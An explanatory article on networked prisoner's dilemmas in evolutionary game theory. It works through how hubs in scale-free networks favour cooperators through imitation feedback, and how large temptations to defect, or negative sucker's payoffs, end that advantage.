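# Why cooperators gain from hubs in networked prisoner's dilemmas, and when a large temptation to defect ends the gain

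## What is a networked prisoner's dilemma, and what is a hub?

A networked prisoner's dilemma is a model from evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread without players having to reason them out. Each player occupies a node of a network, plays the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours (the players it is linked to), and from time to time copies a neighbour who has earned more. Biologists, economists and physicists use the model to study how cooperation can last among individuals who would each do better by not cooperating. Simulations since the mid-2000s have found much more cooperation on networks where a few nodes, called hubs, have very many neighbours.

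### The game

The mathematician Albert Tucker gave the prisoner's dilemma its story in 1950, which Szabó and Fáth retell in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Police hold two burglars in separate cells without enough evidence to convict them of the burglary, and the prosecutor offers both the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves three years. If both stay silent, each serves one year on a minor charge. If both confess, each serves two years. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

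The general version replaces the prison terms with four payoffs. Two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) follows a common convention and fixes R = 1 and P = 0, so that only T (above 1) and S (below 0) can vary. A player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, because a defector gets T instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of S against another defector. Yet two defectors get 0 each, while two cooperators get 1 each.

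Cooperation dies out in a well-mixed population, where players meet at random. Suppose a share ρ of the population cooperates and each player has z games with random opponents. A cooperator earns z[ρ + S(1 − ρ)] on average and a defector earns zTρ. The defector's lead is z[(T − 1)ρ − S(1 − ρ)], which is positive at every ρ because T is above 1 and S is below 0. Under the replicator equation, the standard description of such a population, ρ changes at a rate of −ρ(1 − ρ) times this lead, so ρ falls toward zero. Raising z doesn't change the outcome, because it multiplies both payoffs equally.

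Many network studies simplify further by setting S = 0. In this weak prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator who meets a defector earns zero, just as a defector would, and only T varies. In a well-mixed population, defectors still earn z(T − 1)ρ more than cooperators.

Those studies often stop at T = 2 because the game is supposed to represent a situation in which mutual cooperation is the best a pair can do. Two players who meet repeatedly and take turns exploiting each other average (T + S)/2 per round. If T + S is greater than 2, this is more than the 1 per round they would get from steady cooperation. With S = 0, that happens when T is greater than 2. The players in most network models cannot take turns, because each uses one strategy against all its neighbours until it copies another, so the dynamics need not change abruptly at T = 2.

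The study of the game on fixed networks began in 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May put a weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice. In one version, each player has eight neighbours and, after every round, copies whoever scored highest among those eight and itself. Cooperators survive there by clustering. Along a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector facing it has only three and earns 3T. Szabó and Fáth show that cooperators advance along such a border as long as T is below 5/3. But a lattice has no hubs, because every player has the same number of neighbours.

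### Degree, hubs and leaves

A node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. A hub is a node whose degree is far above the network's average, and a leaf is a node with few neighbours, in the simplest case only the hub. Three kinds of network recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in how much degree varies from node to node.

In a regular network, such as a lattice, every node has the same degree. A random regular graph also has equal degrees, but its nodes are joined at random.

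The random network of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi has a fixed number of nodes and joins each pair with the same probability. Degrees vary little because they follow a Poisson distribution, which falls so fast above the average that the network has almost no hubs.

Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, found a very different pattern in data on film actors who had appeared together, web pages and scientific citations. In each, the share of nodes with degree k fell roughly as a power of k, which allows a few enormous hubs. Such networks are called scale-free. To explain them, Barabási and Albert proposed a growth rule. The network starts with a few nodes. Each step adds one new node with m links to existing nodes, where node i is chosen with probability k_i/Σk_j, its degree divided by the sum of all degrees. A node with ten links is therefore five times as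 likely to receive the next one as a node with two.

This favours nodes that join early. A node that joined at step t_i has a degree of about m√(t/t_i) by step t. With m = 2 and 10,000 steps, the node from step 1 ends with about 200 neighbours, the node from step 100 with about 20, and a node from halfway through with fewer than three. The average degree is 2m, here 4, because every link adds one to the degree of two nodes. The share of nodes with degree k settles at about 2m²/k³, and the share with degree k or more at about m²/k², so about 25 of the 10,000 nodes have at least 40 neighbours, ten times the average. On an Erdős–Rényi network with the same average degree, the chance that a given node reaches 40 neighbours is less than one in 10²⁵.

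Barabási and Albert also removed each half of the rule in turn. When the network grew but newcomers chose their partners evenly, the distribution of links fell off exponentially instead of following a power law, and the large hubs disappeared. When links went preferentially to well-connected nodes but no nodes joined, the network gained links until every node was connected to every other. Growth also matters for cooperation because the oldest nodes, which become the hubs, tend to be neighbours of one another.

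### One round of the standard model

Santos and colleagues use a procedure that many later papers share. Every player plays one game with each of its neighbours, using the same strategy against all of them, and adds up what it earns. Then each player x picks one neighbour y at random. If y earned no more than x, nothing happens. If y earned more, x takes over y's strategy with probability

(P_y − P_x) / [k_max(T − S)],

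where P_x and P_y are the two players' totals (P without a subscript remains the payoff for mutual defection) and k_max is the larger of their two degrees. The denominator is the greatest gap that could possibly open between them, with one player earning T from k_max neighbours and the other earning S from as many, so the probability never exceeds 1. All players update at the same moment, and the next round begins. The rule is called proportional imitation, and in other settings the economist Karl Schlag and the physicist Dirk Helbing had studied it in the late 1990s.

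A network of six players illustrates this. The hub, H, is linked to A, B, E and F. F is also linked to G, and there are no other links. E and F defect, while the other four cooperate. They all play the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5.

| Player | Neighbours | Strategy | Total payoff | Payoff per neighbour | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | A, B, E, F | cooperate | 2 | 0.5 | 1/24 |
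| A | H | cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | H | cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | H | defect | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/12 |
| F | H, G | defect | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| G | F | cooperate | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H earns 1 from each of A and B and nothing from the two defectors. F earns 1.5 from H and 1.5 from G. In the update, H can copy only F, the one neighbour that earned more. H picks F one time in four and then copies it with probability (3 − 2)/(4 × 1.5) = 1/6, so the overall probability is 1/24. E can compare itself only with H, which earned half a point more, and becomes a cooperator with probability 0.5/(4 × 1.5) = 1/12. A and B also compare themselves with H, but they already share its strategy. G is certain to become a defector, because it earned nothing, its only neighbour earned 3, and 3/(2 × 1.5) = 1. About 88 per cent of the time, G's switch is the only change. F then earns 1.5 in the next round, because G now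 defects, and H, still on 2, has the highest total in the network.

### Two ways to count payoffs, two ways to count success

The outcome of that example depends on the players comparing their total payoffs, called accumulated payoffs. They could instead compare averaged payoffs, shown in the column of payoffs per neighbour, which are each player's total divided by their degree. H's payoff would then be 0.5 instead of 2, well below E's 1.5. E would no longer have any reason to copy the hub, and the hub might copy E.

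Degree matters more when payoffs are accumulated, meaning summed over all of a player's neighbours, than when they are averaged. In the weak game, a cooperator with 100 neighbours, half of them defectors, accumulates 50. A defector with four neighbours, all cooperators, accumulates 4T, which is at most 8 if T is no larger than 2. If payoffs are averaged instead, the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector earns T, so the defector does much better. Both accumulated and averaged payoffs are commonly used. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) added a parameter that moves a model gradually from accumulated to averaged payoffs in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*.

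Studies also differ in how they measure the success of cooperation. One measure is the stationary level of cooperation, which is the average share of cooperators after a long run that began with many players of both types. Santos and colleagues randomly assign half of 10,000 players to cooperate and half to defect, let 10,000 generations pass, and average the share of cooperators over the next 1,000. They repeat this 100 times on ten different networks of each type.

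The other measure is the fixation probability, the chance that a single cooperator in a population of N players, all the rest defectors, spreads by reproduction or imitation until everyone cooperates. It is usually compared with 1/N, the chance if payoffs made no difference.

A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because a strategy that persists easily once it is common may still struggle to spread when it is rare. The measures also differ technically. Without mutation, imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses, so a population in which everyone plays the same strategy can no longer change. Many simulated populations never reach that state. Szabó and Fáth report that under Nowak and May's rule of copying the best scorer, a lattice can freeze with single defectors scattered among the cooperators. If players sometimes copy a neighbour who earned less, no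 mixture can freeze, but the population may still take a very long time to become uniform. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) found that on networks with equal degrees, a mixed population can stay near the same balance of cooperators and defectors for as long as the simulation runs. They also note that under proportional imitation, a scale-free network can get stuck in a mixture close to full cooperation. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) uses a different set-up, in which everyone defects at the start and cooperators keep arising by mutation.

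### The donation game on the same scale

Work on fixation usually describes the dilemma as a donation game. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector does neither. Two cooperators each get b − c, and two defectors each get 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −c and the defector gets b. The key parameter is the ratio r = b/c.

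Dividing all four payoffs by b − c puts this game on the scale used above. R becomes 1, P stays at 0, and

T = r/(r − 1), S = −1/(r − 1).

| b/c | T | S |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | −2 |
| 1.25 | 5 | −4 |

A low benefit-to-cost ratio r therefore means both a large temptation T and a worse sucker's payoff S, since T − 1 and −S both equal 1/(r − 1). Pinheiro and colleagues use this one-parameter game, with S = 1 − T. Because T + S is always 1, taking turns at exploitation never beats mutual cooperation, so T can rise without the limit of 2 used in studies of the weak game.

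The division doesn't change the result of the imitation formula because it shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Santos and colleagues say that adding a constant to every payoff doesn't affect their rule either, but that is true only between players of equal degree. Because payoffs are accumulated, a hub with 100 neighbours would receive the constant 100 times, while a leaf with one neighbour would receive it once.

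The same T also hinders cooperators more in the donation game than in the weak game. The cooperator with 100 neighbours, half of them defectors, accumulates 50 in the weak game whatever T is. In the donation game it accumulates 25 at T = 1.5, 0 at T = 2, and −50 at T = 3, because each defecting neighbour reduces its total payoff.

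## Why does a hub reward a cooperator more than a defector over time?

At any moment, a player on a hub earns more by defecting. Suppose the hub has k neighbours, n of whom cooperate. A defector earns nT and a cooperator earns n + (k − n)S, so the defector earns n(T − 1) − (k − n)S more. This difference is positive whenever the hub has a cooperating neighbour, because T is above 1 and S is never above 0. With 50 neighbours, 25 of them cooperators, a defector earns 42.5 in the weak game at T = 1.7 and a cooperator earns 25.

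Yet cooperators end up on most of the hubs in many simulations. This does not contradict the comparison above, because that comparison holds the neighbours' strategies fixed. In the model, the neighbours copy successful players, and a hub's payoff depends on which strategies they adopt.

### Unequal degrees can reverse the ranking

Santos and colleagues compare a cooperator who has N1 neighbours with a defector who has N2. Each has the same number of defecting neighbours, N_D. Their accumulated payoffs are

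cooperator: N1 − (1 − S)N_D

defector: (N2 − N_D)T.

If N1 and N2 are equal, as on a lattice, the defector earns more for the reason already given, but the cooperator can earn more if they differ. For example, at T = 1.7 and S = 0, a cooperator with 50 neighbours, ten of them defectors, earns 40, while a defector with 20 neighbours, ten of them defectors, earns 17.

A defector at the hub benefits from the same arithmetic. With 50 neighbours, the defector would earn 68, while a cooperator with 20 neighbours would earn 10. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that defectors can also profit from extra links by exploiting more cooperators. A high degree therefore can't explain by itself why the player at the hub is so often a cooperator.

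### How copying changes a hub's income

A player on a hub usually earns far more than its neighbours, so they tend to copy it whichever strategy it uses. When a cooperating neighbour copies a defecting hub, the hub loses T per round because it can no longer exploit that neighbour. When a defecting neighbour copies a cooperating hub, the hub gains 1 − S per round. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) describes this as negative feedback for successful defectors and positive feedback for successful cooperators.

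At the hub with 50 neighbours, a defector's income falls from 42.5 to 8.5 if copying leaves it with 5 cooperating neighbours, while a cooperator's income rises from 25 to 45 if copying gives it 45 cooperating neighbours. The cooperator goes from earning 17.5 points less than a defector would in the same position to earning 36.5 points more.

Proportional imitation gives a rough idea of how fast this happens. Suppose all 50 neighbours are leaves with no other links. A cooperating leaf next to a defecting hub earns nothing, so it copies the hub with probability 42.5/(50 × 1.7) = 0.5. A defecting leaf next to a cooperating hub earns 1.7, so it copies the hub with probability (25 − 1.7)/(50 × 1.7) ≈ 0.27. The defecting hub therefore converts its neighbours faster at first, but the faster it converts them, the faster its own income falls. Repeating the calculation with the average numbers gives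 the following course.

| Updates | Defecting hub: cooperating neighbours | Defecting hub: payoff | Cooperating hub: cooperating neighbours | Cooperating hub: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 42.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 21.3 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 49.3 | 49.3 |

The ranking reverses after one update. The defector's decline then slows, since leaves are less likely to copy a hub that earns less. Neither hub changes its strategy here, because no leaf earns more than its hub.

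Leaves in real networks have other neighbours, who may keep them from following the hub. Szabó and Fáth describe a simulation that allows for this, in which a cooperating hub and a defecting hub are neighbours and each has 49 other neighbours, half of whom cooperate at the start. T is 1.5. The 98 outer players can copy their hub, but they also adopt one another's strategies at random with probability 0.1, which represents the influence of the rest of the network. On average over 1,000 runs, cooperators became more common around the cooperating hub and rarer around the defecting one. The defecting hub earned more at first, but the cooperating hub earned more later, which made its strategy the better one to copy, even for the defecting hub. According to Szabó and Fáth, this requires that both hubs have many neighbours and that the random copying is not too strong. Strong random copying would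 keep the two neighbourhoods alike, so the defecting hub would keep earning more.

Pacheco and colleagues also find that a cooperating hub overtakes a defecting leaf more easily than it overtakes a defecting hub, because a leaf has few cooperators to exploit. Leaves therefore tend to switch to cooperation first, and each one that does adds to the cooperating hub's income before that hub has to compete with a defecting hub.

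### Which players hold the hubs in simulations

If this account is right, defectors should disappear from well-connected nodes more than from other nodes. *Graph topology plays a determinant role in the evolution of cooperation* (Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco, 2006) reports simulations on scale-free networks. In their review of these simulations, Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators were most common on the highest-degree nodes.

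Szolnoki and colleagues found a similar pattern at T = 1.5 with three degree classes. They made conditions steadily worse for cooperators by moving from accumulated towards averaged payoffs. Cooperation declined first among players with few neighbours, then in the middle degree class, and last on the hubs.

Such counts show which strategy the hubs follow but not how they came to follow it. One of Szolnoki and colleagues' runs with accumulated payoffs shows the sequence. The last defecting hub became a cooperator after about 16,000 steps, where one step gives each player one chance to update on average. The share of cooperators in the network then rose sharply, because the defectors around that hub copied its new strategy. The long wait was possible because the feedback weakens a defecting hub without removing it. A hub surrounded by defectors earns little, but its leaves may earn even less,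 so it can keep defecting until it meets a cooperator who earns more.

### Many games, influence and slow replacement

The phrase "the advantage of hubs" covers three different things. A hub plays many games, which raises its accumulated payoff. It has influence because many players consider copying it. And its occupant may keep the same strategy for a long time. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) combines all three in one explanation: hubs play more games and so earn more, their neighbours tend to imitate them, and they hardly ever copy neighbours who earn less.

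A hub's influence depends on how often its neighbours pick it for comparison, as well as on its payoff. A leaf whose only link is to the hub picks it every round. If a hub has 50 neighbours with two links each, then on average they pick it 25 times per round, while it picks any one of them once in 50 rounds. The hub itself rarely switches strategy because few of its neighbours earn more, although it gets one chance per round like every other node.

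In the standard model, much of the rest of the effect comes from the large number of games a hub plays. Szolnoki and colleagues measured how often players of each degree passed on their strategy and how often they changed it. With accumulated payoffs, players of medium and high degree almost never changed strategy and only spread their own. With fully averaged payoffs, where extra games bring no extra income, the pattern reversed, and only players with few neighbours passed on their strategies.

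Other models give players one of these advantages without the others. In *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Szolnoki and Szabó (2007) used lattices on which everyone has four neighbours and so plays the same number of games. They chose half of the players at random and made neighbours copy them at only a tenth of the usual rate. Cooperators could then survive at higher temptations than on the same lattice with equal influence, and they were more common among the influential players. Cooperation hardly changed when Szolnoki and Szabó instead made half of the players slower to learn from others, or when they slowed copying in both directions along randomly chosen links, so the gain came from some players being copied more readily than others.

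This benefit disappeared when players made almost no errors in copying, and Szolnoki and Szabó say they could find no simple explanation for it. *Promoting cooperation in social dilemmas via simple coevolutionary rules* (2008) attributes a related result to the feedback described above. On a grid, a defector whom others readily copy soon has mostly defecting neighbours, so it earns less and loses its influential position to a cooperator. An influential player can therefore act as a hub without having more links than other players.

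Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, isolated the effect of hubs changing strategy less often. They used averaged payoffs, so hubs gained nothing from playing more games, and varied how often each player updated its strategy. Every run of their donation game began with one cooperator. They looked for the critical benefit-to-cost ratio, (b/c)*, above which selection favours cooperation. When everyone updated equally often, scale-free networks had the highest (b/c)* of the four network types tested, making them the worst for cooperation. When a player with k neighbours updated at a rate of 1/k, so hubs updated least often, scale-free networks had the lowest. When the rate was k, so hubs updated most often, scale-free networks were even worse for cooperation than with equal rates.

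Meng and colleagues explain this with two linked hubs, each surrounded by leaves. When cooperation takes over, it usually spreads from one hub to its leaves, then to the other hub and finally to that hub's leaves. If the first hub copies a defecting leaf too early, this spread fails. Infrequent updating keeps the hub cooperative long enough for its leaves to copy it.

Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, slowed replacement differently, by letting players give weight to their own strategy and payoff when they update. Cooperation did better on a scale-free network when hubs gave their own experience more weight than leaves gave theirs, but this effect reversed slightly when the average weight was low. On a regular network, it made no difference which players gave their own experience more weight.

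That agrees with Szolnoki and Szabó's result for slow learners on lattices. Slow replacement seems to help when it gives players with many neighbours more time to spread their strategy. But Meng et al. and Wang both assume weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect whom players copy, so their results don't show how much slow replacement contributes in the standard model, where payoff differences matter far more.

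### From a dilemma to a coordination problem

The feedback needs enough cooperators to get started. A cooperating hub with very few cooperating neighbours earns too little for others to copy it, and a cooperator on a leaf has to reach a hub first. Pinheiro and colleagues measured what this means for a whole population. At each step of their model, one random player x picks a random neighbour y and copies it with probability

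1 / [1 + e^(−β(P_y − P_x))],

where β sets how strongly the two accumulated payoffs matter. This is the Fermi rule, under which players sometimes copy a neighbour who earned less.

Their measure, the average gradient of selection, is

G(j) = p⁺(j) − p⁻(j).

Here p⁺(j) is the average probability that a population with j cooperators gains one in the next step, and p⁻(j) is the average probability that it loses one. p⁺ is the sum of each defector's chance of picking and copying a cooperating neighbour, divided by the population size. p⁻ is calculated the same way from each cooperator's chance of picking and copying a defecting neighbour. A positive G means that cooperation tends to grow from that point. The results for each network type are averages over 20 million runs on 1,000 networks, each with 1,000 players and an average degree of 4. The runs covered every possible starting number of cooperators.

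In a well-mixed population, G is negative at every mix of cooperators and defectors, and cooperation declines. On random networks where everyone has four neighbours, G is positive over a wide middle range and turns negative when cooperators become very common. These populations linger near the share of cooperators at which G turns negative, and that share is smaller when T is larger.

On Barabási–Albert networks, G is negative below a certain share of cooperators, where defectors tend to take over, and positive above it, where cooperators do. Pinheiro and colleagues compare this with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the better choice if enough others cooperate too. Each pair of neighbours still plays a prisoner's dilemma, but the population as a whole behaves as if it faced a coordination problem. As the temptation T grows, cooperators need a larger share of the population before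 they tend to take over.

The threshold also changes during a run. At the start, cooperators and defectors are scattered at random, so cooperators have no more cooperating neighbours than defectors. Copying gradually surrounds cooperators with other cooperators, which lowers the threshold. Cooperation succeeds if enough cooperators survive until the threshold drops below their share of the population. Pinheiro and colleagues illustrate this with two runs at T = 1.25, S = −0.25 and β = 0.1, both starting with half of the players cooperating. One run ended in full cooperation and the other in full defection.

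Pacheco and colleagues had already found such a threshold on scale-free networks of 500 players, but they calculated it for artificial arrangements in which each player had at least one neighbour with the same strategy. Pinheiro and colleagues used the arrangements that arose during evolution, so they could follow the threshold over time. But G depends only on the number of cooperators, not on their positions. Three hundred cooperators on the largest hubs have better prospects than three hundred on leaves, so the threshold is an average and not a fixed limit for every population.

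### A different route: unequal mobility

Hubs can also favour cooperators in a model without copying. *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (Roy, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) treats each node as a site that holds a whole population, whose members play a public goods game. Cooperators contribute to a common pot, which grows by a fixed factor, and everyone in the group shares it equally. Individuals reproduce according to their payoffs, die, and move along the links to other sites. Without movement, defectors outnumber cooperators about five to one at every site.

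Roy and colleagues let defectors move 100 times as fast as cooperators on a Barabási–Albert network with 1,000 sites and an average degree of 10. Cooperators came to outnumber defectors at about 35 per cent of the sites, although defectors remained more numerous overall. Cooperative majorities were more than twice as common among the best-connected fifth of sites as among the least-connected fifth.

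In the mobility model, cooperators accumulate at hubs because they move more slowly than defectors. Cooperators who multiply at a site tend to stay there, while defectors who profit from them soon spread to other sites. This difference has its strongest effect at hubs because a site's exchange with the rest of the network is proportional to its degree. Starting from an even distribution, the pattern appears only if defectors move more than about 17.55 times as fast as cooperators. In the standard networked dilemma, nobody moves and both types follow the same rules. A hub in that model is a single player who gains from converting its neighbours.

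The link between degree and cooperation is also weak in the mobility model, where the correlation between a site's degree and whether cooperators form the majority there is only about 0.17. Roy and colleagues attribute this partly to sites that have two stable states, one with many cooperators and one dominated by defectors. Small initial differences can determine which state such a site reaches, so defectors still dominate some hubs.

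## How large must the temptation be before a cooperator loses a hub?

Under proportional imitation, a player only copies a neighbour who earned more. A cooperator on a hub therefore keeps cooperating as long as none of its defecting neighbours earns more than it does. The value of T at which a defecting neighbour starts to earn more depends on how many cooperators surround the hub and how many surround that neighbour, so two hubs in the same network can have very different limits. Taking a hub back from a defector requires a separate condition, which is usually much harder to meet.

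### A single star

The simplest network with a hub is a star, in which a centre has n leaves and the leaves have no other neighbours. Suppose the centre and m of the leaves cooperate. The centre earns 1 from each cooperating leaf and S from each defecting one. A defecting leaf earns T, because the centre is the only player it can exploit. The centre is safe if

T < m + S(n − m).

The cooperating leaves then keep cooperating too, because they can copy only the centre. Each defecting leaf earns less than the centre and eventually copies it, which raises the centre's payoff further. A star that meets the condition once therefore ends in full cooperation. *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation* (Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2008) expresses the same result as a number of leaves. Cooperation takes over if the centre and more than (T − Sn)/(1 − S)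 leaves cooperate, and every other mixed start ends in full defection.

The sucker's payoff makes a large difference. The table shows a cooperating centre with 20 leaves.

| S | Limit on T with 10 cooperating leaves | Cooperating leaves needed at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| −1 | 0 | 11 |

At S = −1, the centre loses as much to ten defectors as it gains from ten cooperators, so it earns nothing and cannot withstand any temptation above 1. In the donation game, where S = 1 − T, the limit on T becomes n/(n − m + 1). For this star, that is about 1.8, equivalent to a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 2.2.

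A centre beyond its limit can still keep cooperating for a long time. If S = 0, T = 12 and ten of the 20 leaves cooperate, the centre earns 10 and each defecting leaf earns 12. Each round, the centre picks a defecting leaf half the time and then copies it with probability (12 − 10)/(20 × 12) = 1/120, so it keeps cooperating for 240 rounds on average. The leaves don't change strategy during that time, because the defecting leaves earn more than the centre and so don't copy it.

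This slowness comes from dividing by the larger degree in the imitation formula. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*, point out that this slows changes to and from a hub when payoffs are small compared with its degree. Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation in changing environments*, saw an extreme case on scale-free networks of 120,000 players. A few very well-connected cooperators, never more than 14, kept cooperating throughout the observation period although they were separate from the main group of cooperators. Their chance of switching was extremely small but above zero.

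If the centre defects instead, it earns mT from m cooperating leaves, while each of those leaves earns S, which is zero or less. The centre therefore never copies a cooperating leaf, even if T is 1.01 and 19 of the 20 leaves cooperate. The leaves switch to defection one after another until the whole star defects. In a star, then, a cooperator can hold the centre up to a certain temptation, but once a defector holds it, cooperators cannot retake it at any T above 1.

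### Links among the leaves

In most networks, a hub's neighbours are also linked to one another. Floría and colleagues call a star with such extra links a crown and its centre the head. In a crown, a defecting outer player can exploit its cooperating outer neighbours as well as the head. If it has k links, including the one to the head, it can earn up to kT.

Floría and colleagues give a condition that keeps a cooperating head safe whatever most of the outer players do. Suppose n_C of the n outer players cooperate and have no links to the remaining outer players. They can copy only the head and one another, so they keep cooperating as long as the head does. The head then earns at least n_C + S(n − n_C), even if everyone else defects. If k_max is the highest degree among the remaining outer players, the head is safe when

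n_C + S(n − n_C) > T·k_max.

Every player in the crown then ends up cooperating. Suppose a head has 50 outer players, 20 of them in the protected group, and the others have at most four links each. At S = 0, the condition guarantees that the head is safe if T is below 5. At S = −0.5, the head's guaranteed payoff falls from 20 to 5, and the limit on T drops to 1.25. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a head with a smaller protected group may survive if enough of the other players happen to cooperate.

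Extra links don't help cooperators retake the head. A cooperating outer player with c cooperating neighbours earns at most c when it is next to a defecting head. The head is linked to that player and to all c neighbours, so it earns at least T(c + 1), which is always more. A cooperator can out-earn a defecting hub only if it has cooperating partners that are not linked to the hub.

### A ratio of cooperative links

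The star and the crown are special cases of a rule that Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues, in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, give for any network in the weak game. A cooperator with x cooperating neighbours earns x. A defector next to it with y cooperating neighbours earns yT. The cooperator is safe from that defector if

x > yT, or T < x/y.

In the star, y is 1, because a defecting leaf has only the centre to exploit. In the crown, y is at most k_max. A hub has to pass this test against each of its defecting neighbours, so the one with the most cooperating neighbours sets the hub's limit.

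The donation game has a different rule. Pinheiro (2011), in *The impact of diversity in the emergence of cooperation*, derives it for a cooperating hub next to a defecting hub or leaf. If the cooperating hub has z neighbours in all, it earns bx − cz, and the defector earns by. The hub is safe if

x − y > z·c/b.

The hub's limit now depends on its degree and on the difference between the two numbers of cooperating neighbours. The table compares the two games for a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, 40 of whom cooperate.

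| Cooperating neighbours of the defector (y) | Limit on T, weak game | Limit on T, donation game | Benefit-to-cost ratio at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

A cooperator loses a hub to a defecting leaf at a much smaller temptation in the donation game than in the weak game. Against a defecting hub with 25 cooperating neighbours, a small temptation is enough in both games, and the sucker's payoff makes little difference.

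A negative S also means that extra links can hurt a cooperator. If a share q of its neighbours cooperate, a cooperating hub earns q + S(1 − q) per link. This is negative when q is below −S/(1 − S), which is one third at S = −0.5 and one half at S = −1. Below that share, a larger hub loses more, and any defector with a cooperating neighbour earns more than the hub does. This helps explain why Santos and colleagues found that a negative S deterred cooperation on scale-free networks more than a high T did.

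Pacheco and colleagues conclude that when each game has a fixed cost, it is harder for a larger hub to gain the advantage. This is true if the hub's lead in cooperating neighbours, x − y, stays the same as the hub grows. At b/c = 2, the lead must exceed 10 for a hub with 20 neighbours and 50 for a hub with 100. But size can help if the proportion of cooperating neighbours stays the same instead. If three quarters of each hub's neighbours cooperate and the competing defector has two cooperating neighbours, the hubs' leads are 13 and 73, which exceed the thresholds by 3 and 23.

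### Groups that cooperate permanently

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues use their rule to explain how groups of cooperators survive. In their simulations of the weak game, players eventually fell into three classes: permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and players who kept switching. Switching players always stood between the permanent cooperators and the permanent defectors, so the two were never neighbours.

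A group of permanent cooperators is stable if each member passes the test against every neighbour who might defect. Because neighbours outside the group keep switching strategies, a cautious calculation includes only permanent cooperators in x, but includes in y every neighbour of the defector who might ever cooperate.

A cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour earns less than a defecting neighbour at any T above 1. A chain of cooperators therefore loses any end member that has a defecting neighbour, while in a closed loop every member has at least two cooperating neighbours. In a triangle of cooperators, each member earns 2 from the other two, so the triangle resists a defector linked to only one member if T is below 2. A defector linked to two members earns 2T, which is more than either of them earns at any T above 1.

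This is why Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues stress that stable groups contain many loops. On their scale-free networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single group, and the hubs connected loops that would otherwise have been separate. A hub in many loops also has a large x, and so a high limit of its own.

### Two linked stars

A hub that passes the test is completely safe, but one that fails may still survive. Suppose two stars with 20 leaves each are linked at their centres. Half of the leaves in each star cooperate, one centre cooperates, the other defects, and S = 0. The cooperating centre has ten cooperating neighbours, and the defecting centre has eleven, including the cooperating centre. The ratio is 10/11, so the cooperating centre fails the test at every T above 1.

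At T = 1.5, the cooperating centre earns 10 in the first round and the defecting centre earns 11 × 1.5 = 16.5. The cooperating centre has a 1 in 21 chance of picking the defecting centre from among its neighbours, and then copies it with probability (16.5 − 10)/(21 × 1.5) ≈ 0.21, so its overall chance of switching is about 1 per cent. The leaves change much faster because they always compare themselves with their centre. A cooperating leaf of the defecting centre switches with probability 16.5/31.5 ≈ 0.52, and a defecting leaf of the cooperating centre switches with probability (10 − 1.5)/31.5 ≈ 0.27.

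After one update, the defecting centre has on average 4.8 cooperating leaves left, and its payoff falls to 8.6 because some of its leaves have copied its defection. The cooperating centre has 12.7 and earns 12.7, overtaking the defecting centre. It had only about a 1 per cent chance of switching to defection during the update. The same calculation for higher temptations gives the following results.

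| | T = 1.5 | T = 5 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating centre's first payoff | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Defecting centre's first payoff | 16.5 | 55 | 110 |
| Chance that a cooperating leaf of the defecting centre switches | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Chance that a defecting leaf of the cooperating centre switches | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Chance that the cooperating centre copies its rival in the first round | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
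| Updates before the cooperating centre leads, using average numbers | 1 | 7 | never |

The defecting centre loses its cooperating leaves at the same rate in all three cases, because T multiplies its payoff but the imitation formula then divides by T. A higher temptation still hurts the cooperating centre, because the defecting centre earns more than it for longer. The defecting leaves around the cooperating centre also earn more, so they are less likely to copy it.

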